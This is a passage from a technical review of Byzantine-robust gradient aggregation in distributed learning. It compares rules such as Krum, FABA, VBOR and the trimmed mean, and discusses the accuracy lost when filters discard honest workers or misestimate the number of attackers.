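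| Rule | MNIST, 6 of 20 Byzantine, 50% sorted | MNIST, 6 of 20, 70% sorted | CIFAR-10, 4 of 25, 40% sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 50.3% | 10.2% | 39.9% |
| Geometric median | 9.6% | 9.4% | 53.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.8% | 9.2% | 51.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 10.3% | 46.8% |
| Huber loss (equivalent to centred clipping) | 9.8% | 9.8% | 42.2% |
| Truncated-quadratic loss | 93.4% | 92.1% | 68.2% |

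(Some of the worst-case figures printed in the paper for CIFAR-10 disagree with its results for individual attacks. The table uses the individual results. The trimmed mean's worst case, for example, is 46.8%, not 62.0%.)

The advantage comes from attacks with large vectors. The attackers who reversed the gradient also enlarged it, to seven times the length of the honest average in the MNIST tests shown here, while Karimireddy and colleagues had used a version only a tenth as long as that average. A rule that ignores distant vectors does well against the large version. Under two attacks that stay closer to the honest gradients, the Huber loss did slightly better with half the MNIST data sorted, at 95.1% against 93.4% under "A Little Is Enough" and 96.3% against 95.0% under mimic.

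Wang and colleagues also retested the two earlier remedies on MNIST against the enlarged reversed gradients, and the truncated-quadratic loss outperformed both throughout. With half the data sorted, rules combined with bucketing failed once more than four of the 20 workers were Byzantine, as expected with groups of two, while neighbour mixing kept accuracy high even with nine Byzantine workers. But with 30% Byzantine workers, rules with mixing failed when more than 80% of the data was sorted, because an honest worker's nearest neighbours then included too many attackers.

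Two groups that did not design bucketing have tested it and found it fragile when there are many attackers, and one has confirmed that mixing helps, within limits. The results above for SpectralKrum and the truncated-quadratic loss come from the groups that proposed them. Tripathi and colleagues released their code and logs, which makes their results easier to check.

### Why the error floor remains

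Every method described so far computes its output from the workers' vectors alone, so it gives the same result in both cases of the previous section's 20-worker example. The error of these methods can approach the floor set by dissimilarity but cannot go below it.

The theory shows that these methods approach the floor only in how the error scales with the number of attackers. With 100 workers, four of them Byzantine, and exact gradients, the guarantee for Krum allows a squared gradient of up to $9.4\,G^2$ with neighbour mixing and $24\,G^2$ without it, while the floor is $0.011\,G^2$. Halving the number of attackers roughly halves both the floor and the guarantee with mixing, so the guarantee remains more than 800 times the floor. Real performance may lie anywhere between the two.

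Getting below the floor requires information that the received vectors do not contain. This can be either data that the server trusts or an assumption, such as that one model fits every honest worker's data.

### Filtering around trusted data

If the server owns all the training data, it can avoid the problem by giving several workers the same examples, as DETOX does. In federated learning, the server may have only a small clean dataset. It can compute a gradient on this dataset at each step and discard any worker's vector that lies too far from that gradient. FLTrust, a 2021 method that Tripathi and colleagues describe, instead weights each worker's update by its cosine similarity to the server's update from the clean data, which measures how closely their directions agree.

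Trusted data can break the tie in the example with 20 workers. The two possible honest averages differ by $\mu z/4$ at every model, so a trusted gradient with an error below half that distance is enough to identify the correct one. Trusted data can even help when most workers are Byzantine, which no rule that uses only the workers' vectors can tolerate.

Zhao and Wan point out that filtering around a trusted gradient leaves an error of order $\sqrt{d/N_A}$, where $N_A$ is the number of trusted examples. Up to a constant, this is no better than training on the trusted examples alone. Their own method first runs the variance-direction filter above. The server then uses the trusted average only in the $p$ directions where the workers' vectors still vary too much, and the workers' average in all the others. In the running example with 10,000 parameters and equal noise, a gradient on 400 trusted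 examples typically has an error of 0.5. If the server uses that gradient in only ten directions, the trusted set contributes an error of about 0.016.

The attackers must not know the trusted examples. If they control half the workers and know the trusted average, they can send reflections of the honest vectors through that average. The server then receives two equally large groups at the same distance from the trusted average and cannot tell which is honest.

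All of this assumes that the trusted set is representative. Suppose each worker holds a single digit, and the server's trusted set contains equal numbers of the digits 0 to 8 but no nines. At the start of training, in the ten bias coordinates, a worker's gradient lies 0.94 from the trusted gradient if the worker holds any digit from 0 to 8, and 1.05 from it if the worker holds nines. A server that discards gradients more than 1 away from the trusted gradient therefore removes all the honest workers with nines and keeps the other honest workers.

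Cosine similarity is even more misleading here. In these coordinates, the trusted gradient lowers the score for a nine and slightly raises the scores for all other digits, while the gradient from a worker with nines points in the opposite direction. Its cosine similarity to the trusted gradient is −1, the same as for an attacker who reverses the trusted gradient. More trusted examples from the same source would make the trusted gradient more precise, but those examples would still include no nines.

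## What accuracy is lost by discarding honest workers?

A filter configured for four Byzantine workers discards gradients at every step, whether or not anyone attacks. If the configured number of Byzantine workers, $\hat f$, is larger than the actual number, $f$, some of the discarded gradients must be honest.

Discarding honest workers reduces accuracy in two ways. The server averages fewer gradients, so its output is noisier. The discarded gradients are also not a random sample, so the average of the rest may be biased. Smaller steps and longer training average out noise, but a bias that points the same way at every step remains.

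### The cost in noise

With iid data, the average of $k$ independent honest gradients has variance $\sigma^2/(bk)$. Suppose a filter keeps 16 of 20 gradients. If four workers are Byzantine and the filter removes exactly those four, it loses no accuracy. If all 20 are honest, the variance is 25% higher than that of the plain average. Keeping only one gradient at random would waste the work of the other 19 machines and give 20 times the variance of the plain average.

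Krum also keeps one gradient, the one with the most compact neighbourhood, which tends to be a central one. With a single parameter, this is much more accurate than choosing at random, because many honest values lie near $g$. For 20 workers, $\hat f=4$ and normal noise, Krum's variance is roughly four times that of the plain average, according to a large-sample approximation.

With many parameters, no honest gradient is much closer to $g$ than the others. In the earlier example with 10,000 parameters and equal noise, honest gradients lie in a thin shell around $g$, and their squared distances from it vary by only 1.4%. The closest of 20 gradients then has a squared distance about 2.6% below average. Even if Krum always selected the closest gradient, the variance of its output would be 19.5 times that of the plain average.

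### How many more steps training needs

El-Mhamdi and colleagues express this loss as a slowdown, which is the number of steps averaging needs divided by the number a rule needs when no worker is Byzantine. They give $(n-\hat f-2)/n$ for Multi-Krum, up to $1/n$ for Krum, and $(n-2\hat f-2)/n$ for multi-Bulyan, their combination of Multi-Krum and Bulyan. With 20 workers and $\hat f=4$, these are 0.7, 0.05 and 0.5.

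The figure for multi-Bulyan is a rough count. With these numbers, the algorithm runs Multi-Krum ten times and removes the best-scoring gradient after each run. It then averages, in each coordinate, the two Multi-Krum outputs closest to the median of the removed gradients. Each output is an average of between 5 and 14 gradients, and these groups overlap.

The proof for all three rules rests on one claim, that the error of SGD is inversely proportional to the number of gradients averaged. This holds only when noise dominates. If the loss has curvature at most $L$, a step of size $\gamma$ lowers the expected loss by at least

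$$\gamma\|g\|^2-\frac{L\gamma^2}{2}\Big(\|g\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{bk}\Big),$$

and with the best $\gamma$ this equals

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{2L}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\mathcal N/(bk)},$$

where $\mathcal N=\sigma^2/\|g\|^2$ is the gradient noise scale. Once $bk$ is well above $\mathcal N$, averaging more gradients hardly speeds up training. The table compares the two cases for 20 honest workers and $\hat f=4$, using the noise scale of 128 from the earlier example.

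| Rule | Gradients averaged | Steps relative to averaging, if noise dominates | Steps relative to averaging, $\mathcal N=128$, $b=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABA, or Multi-Krum with $m=16$ | 16 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Multi-Krum with $m=14$ | 14 | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| Multi-Bulyan | 10 | 2 | 1.17 |
| Krum | 1 | 20 | 4.2 |

For every rule except Krum, the extra noise from discarding honest workers therefore does little harm at ordinary batch sizes. It does more harm late in training, when $g$ shrinks and the noise scale usually rises.

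El-Mhamdi and colleagues also measured the effect without attackers. They trained a convolutional network with 431,080 parameters on Fashion-MNIST, using 11 workers, $\hat f=2$ and batch sizes from 5 to 50. Each run lasted 3,000 steps, and they used five random seeds. Multi-Krum and multi-Bulyan reached almost the same accuracy as averaging, although the formulas predict that they need 1.6 and 2.2 times as many steps. A slowdown of that size could easily go unnoticed, because the researchers recorded the highest accuracy at any point in the run. The experiment didn't include Krum.

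The coordinate-wise median did visibly worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain this by treating the median as equivalent to keeping a single gradient, but that is wrong for normal noise. The median of 11 normal values has 0.137 times the variance of one value, about the same as the average of seven, which is how many gradients Multi-Krum averages here. Noise alone therefore shouldn't make the median do worse than Multi-Krum. Bias is a more likely explanation, because gradients from small batches can be strongly skewed.

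### Krum against FABA and VBOR

Xia and colleagues argue that Krum hardly improves on training with a single machine. They compared it with their own filters, FABA and VBOR, using the networks and attacks from their timing tests, with 80 epochs and $b=64$. With two Byzantine workers out of eight, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, FABA and VBOR nearly matched training without Byzantine workers, lagging by at most one or two epochs, while Krum and the geometric median converged much more slowly. The methods ranked in the same order on MNIST with 32 workers, nine of them Byzantine.

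Because the attacks were crude, these tests mostly measure how much accuracy is lost by discarding honest gradients. FABA can average six honest gradients with 8 workers and 23 with 32 workers, while Krum uses only one. The result is therefore in the direction the variance formula predicts. Its size is harder to judge because Xia and colleagues show Krum's accuracy only as curves and used the same learning rate, 0.01, for every rule.

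A slower rule can still produce a good model. In the earlier test by Karimireddy and colleagues on iid digits without attackers, Krum finished only 0.84 points below plain averaging. Still, averaging several vectors seems to help consistently. Bareilles and colleagues list four papers, including the original Krum paper, in which Multi-Krum was both more robust and faster than Krum.

Xia and colleagues expect VBOR to converge more slowly than FABA because it may remove honest gradients, but the two filters' accuracy never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points in their tests on handwritten digits. Both reached between 98.25% and 99.15% accuracy under three kinds of attack, with one, two or three Byzantine workers out of eight.

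VBOR should lose accuracy mainly when nobody attacks. Its threshold $\tau$ is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, so it discards every vector whose squared distance is above average. With normal noise, this is 32% of honest workers for one parameter, 44% for ten equally noisy parameters, 48% for 100 and 49.8% for 10,000. The share approaches half because squared distances in a thin shell scatter almost symmetrically around their average, however thin the shell is. Discarding about half of the honest workers roughly doubles the variance of the output.

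This loss doesn't occur when a minority of workers collude to send gradients far from the honest ones. By the earlier calculation, every honest gradient then lies within $\tau$ of the mean, so VBOR keeps them all. Xia and colleagues tabulate VBOR's accuracy only for runs with Byzantine workers, so their results don't show how much accuracy it loses when every worker is honest.

Raising the threshold slightly, to $1.1\,\tau$, would remove most of the problem. The limit on the squared distance would then be 21% above average, far outside the shell's 1.4% variation. By the formula given earlier, the server could still expel a distant group of up to 45% of the workers.

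### Selection bias

If an honest 1.05 replaces the attacker's −3 in the six-number example, the values become 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1 and 1.3, and their mean is 1.033.

- FABA with $\hat f=1$ deletes 1.3, the value farthest from the mean, and returns 0.98. Multi-Krum with $m=5$ does the same.
- VBOR has a threshold of 0.152. It deletes both 0.8 and 1.3 and returns 1.025.
- Krum gives 1.0 and 1.05 the same score and returns whichever came from the worker with the smaller identifier.

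When honest noise is symmetric, the next step is as likely to produce an outlier on the other side, so errors like the missing 1.3 cancel over time and only add to the noise.

The errors from discarding honest gradients don't cancel when the noise is skewed. Late in training, most batches may contain no example that the model gets badly wrong, so most gradients are near zero and a few large ones carry the useful information. In one of the earlier two-case examples, an honest gradient is −4 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so $g=-1$. With 20 honest workers, a typical step has five values of −4 and 15 zeros.

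With $\hat f=4$, Krum, VBOR and the median all return 0. FABA and Multi-Krum with $m=16$ each discard four of the five large values and return −0.25. Every worker is honest and the data are iid, yet three of these rules stop training and the other two slow it to a quarter of its speed. Larger batches help here because they make the distribution more symmetric. If each worker averaged 100 such values, its gradient would be nearly normal around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.17, and all the rules would return values close to −1.

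Discarding outliers can also make a single step more accurate. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, an honest gradient lies about 0.1 from $g$ unless its batch contains a rare extreme example. At $b=25$, the plain average of 20 gradients has a typical error of 0.45, nearly all of it from the few steps in which some worker draws a rare example. FABA with $\hat f=4$ removes those gradients, so the rare examples never influence the model. Its error is 0.1, but it points in the same direction at every step, so averaging over steps doesn't reduce it. If the model changes little over more than 20 steps, the mean of the plain averages from those steps is more accurate than FABA.

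There is a limit to how large the bias can be. If a filter drops $\hat f$ of $n$ honest vectors, the deviations of the dropped vectors from the overall mean cancel those of the kept ones. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to both groups gives

$$\text{(shift of the average)}^2\;\le\;\frac{\hat f}{n-\hat f}\,V,$$

where $V$ is the variance of all $n$ vectors. Dropping four out of 20 can therefore move the average by at most half the honest spread. Four vectors dropped at random would typically move it by 0.11 of the spread. In terms of squared error, the worst choice is $n-1$ times as harmful as a random one, which is 19 times here.

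Krum exceeds that limit even on ordinary data, since any single gradient from a thin shell is a full spread away from the average.

### Workers with rare data

On non-iid data, the same workers can be outliers at every step, like the worker in the earlier example that held all the nines while 19 others held the digits 0 to 8.

The worker with the nines stood out in the output biases. If these are representative of the whole gradient, FABA with $\hat f=4$ discards that worker at every step, together with three others that vary from step to step. Each of the 19 common workers then loses about 16% of its gradients, while the worker with the nines loses all of them. Counting the rejected honest gradients would not distinguish this from a 20% loss for every worker.

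The damage is also hard to see in overall accuracy. If the workers hold equal amounts of data and the test images have the same mix of digits, nines make up 5% of the test, so a model that never recognises a nine can still score 95%. The earlier results for Krum and the medians on sorted digits without attackers were misleading for the same reason. To detect such a loss, an operator has to measure accuracy for each class or count how often the filter discards each worker. Those counts alone cannot distinguish an honest worker that is often discarded from a persistent attacker.

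### Comparisons without attackers in 2026

In the attack-free MNIST tests by Ruan and colleagues described earlier, momentum closed the gap to plain averaging caused by noisy batches but not the gap caused by differences between workers' data. When they combined the two difficulties, using single-example batches and a very uneven split of the data, momentum improved every rule but did not fully close the gap. The same happened with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with four examples per batch and a moderately uneven split. They plot these results as curves, which show the order of the methods more clearly than how much accuracy each one lost.

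In the run with noisy batches and a nearly even split, the robust rules did much worse than averaging. This suggests that they introduced bias, since smaller steps would have been enough to remove added noise. Such bias is expected when gradients from single examples are strongly skewed. Momentum averages many such gradients before the server compares them, which makes their distribution more symmetric as well as narrower.

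To analyze training without attackers, Ruan and colleagues replace the robustness coefficient $\kappa$ with a milder one, which measures the error from the average of all $n$ vectors. By the inequality above, this no-attack coefficient is at most $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$ for any filter that averages $n-\hat f$ of the received vectors. For Multi-Krum with 20 workers and $\hat f=4$, this bound is 0.25, compared with 2.58 under attack. The condition $\kappa B^2<1$ then allows $B^2$ up to 4 instead of 0.39, so a cluster with data too dissimilar for any guarantee under attack may still train when nobody attacks. With momentum, the remaining squared error is of order $0.25\,G^2/(1-0.25B^2)$.

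An experiment tested this dependence on a one-parameter problem with only honest workers, using an artificial aggregation rule whose squared error was exactly $\kappa$ times the variance. The final error grew with $B^2$ for $\kappa$ of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and training could withstand less dissimilarity when $\kappa$ was larger.

### Expecting too few Byzantine workers

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call $f$ a contract between the designer of a defence and its user, and leave the choice of its value to others. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when the user chooses the wrong value.

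If $\hat f$ is too low, a rule can lose all protection. If the server uses the trimmed mean with $\hat f=3$ and four attackers all send the same enormous number, one copy survives the trimming and can shift the average by any amount. Chen and colleagues prove that training can then diverge from any starting model and at any constant step size, even on losses that ordinary gradient descent reliably minimizes.

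This theorem applies only to some rules. The geometric and coordinate-wise medians don't use $\hat f$. Krum can withstand one attacker more than $\hat f$ because its neighbour count includes a safety margin. With 20 workers and $\hat f=4$, each score includes 14 neighbours. If five workers are Byzantine, an honest worker still has 14 other honest workers as neighbours, so a remote vector cannot inflate its score.

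Multi-Krum keeps this margin when it averages 14 vectors. When it averages 16, it must include at least one of the five Byzantine vectors, because only 15 are honest. FABA has no margin either, since it deletes four vectors and leaves at least one Byzantine vector in the average.

### Expecting too many

If $\hat f$ is too high, the rule remains robust but its error grows. Chen and colleagues prove that any rule robust against $\hat f$ Byzantine workers has a coefficient of at least

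$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

when only $f\le\hat f$ workers are Byzantine. The proof extends the earlier example of 16 zeros and four ones. Suppose that $\hat f$ honest workers send 1 and everyone else, including the Byzantine workers, sends 0. The rule again has to output 0, which ignores the honest minority completely. The honest average is $p=\hat f/(n-f)$ and the honest variance is $p(1-p)$, so the squared error is $p/(1-p)$ times the variance, which is the bound. The table gives its value for 20 workers.

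| $\hat f$ | No Byzantine workers | Four Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | Too low |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 1.29 |

So $\hat f$ is also the number of honest workers the rule may have to ignore. If four of 20 honest workers share the same rare data and the other 16 send identical gradients, every rule configured for four attackers excludes those four.

*On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) analyses the case without Byzantine workers. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the results, the trimmed mean attains the minimum coefficient, $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$. (One of their remarks misprints this as $\hat f/(n-2\hat f)$.) The coordinate-wise median has a coefficient of 0.82 for 20 workers and the geometric median has a coefficient of 1, regardless of how many attackers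 the operator expects. The medians need no estimate of $f$, but their worst-case loss of accuracy is always that of protecting against nearly half the cluster.

Chen and colleagues show that the squared gradient can stay as high as $\hat fG^2/(n-f-\hat f)$ over a whole training run. Their upper bound, for Krum with neighbour mixing, has the same form but much larger constants. With 20 honest workers and $\hat f=4$, the two bounds are $0.25\,G^2$ and $1{,}890\,G^2$. Both grow with $\hat f$ in the same way, but they are so far apart that they barely constrain the size of the error. The analysis assumes exact gradients, so it gives no loss of accuracy when $G=0$ and omits the loss from extra noise.

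The experiments give a better idea of how much accuracy is lost. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, using the trimmed mean for aggregation. They split the data among the workers with Dirichlet parameters of 0.1 (very uneven), 1 and 10 (nearly even). The Byzantine workers sent random noise, and all workers took 49 or 98 local steps between rounds. The table shows test accuracy for parameters 0.1 and 10.

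| $\hat f$ | No Byzantine workers, very uneven | No Byzantine workers, nearly even | 4 Byzantine, very uneven | 4 Byzantine, nearly even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61% | 80.24% | 10.01% | 10.01% |
| 1 | 62.28% | 79.45% | 12.85% | 10.00% |
| 3 | 51.87% | 78.28% | 11.46% | 25.70% |
| 4 | 48.47% | 77.93% | 54.58% | 75.80% |
| 5 | 47.25% | 77.67% | 49.83% | 75.77% |
| 7 | 43.38% | 77.87% | 43.69% | 74.02% |

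With four attackers, setting the filter to expect three lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 points, while setting it to expect five lowered accuracy by less than 5. When nobody attacked, protecting against four attackers lowered accuracy by about 2 points if the data was nearly even across workers and 17 points if it was very uneven.

In the very uneven split with $\hat f=4$, the model was 6 points more accurate with four attackers than with none. The trimmed mean always removes eight of the 16 values in each coordinate. With random noise of this size, about four of the removed values probably came from attackers, so the server discarded four of 12 honest values instead of eight of 16. As with VBOR, the server removes crude attackers' values in place of honest ones.

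The trimmed mean removes $2\hat f$ values per coordinate, whereas FABA and Multi-Krum remove at most $\hat f$ vectors when they average $n-\hat f$. These two methods might therefore lose less accuracy when $\hat f$ is too high, but this experiment didn't include them.

These accuracies show roughly how likely an attack must be for protection to raise expected accuracy. Suppose that either nobody attacks or four workers send noise as in this test, and that the operator chooses between no protection ($\hat f=0$) and protection against four workers ($\hat f=4$). On nearly even data, protection lowers accuracy by 2.3 points without an attack and raises it by 65.8 points during one, so it raises expected accuracy if the probability of an attack is above 3.4%. On very uneven data, it lowers accuracy by 17.1 points without an attack and raises it by 44.6 during one, so the probability would have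 to be above 28%. Protection would recover less accuracy under a stealthier attack, so both thresholds would be higher.
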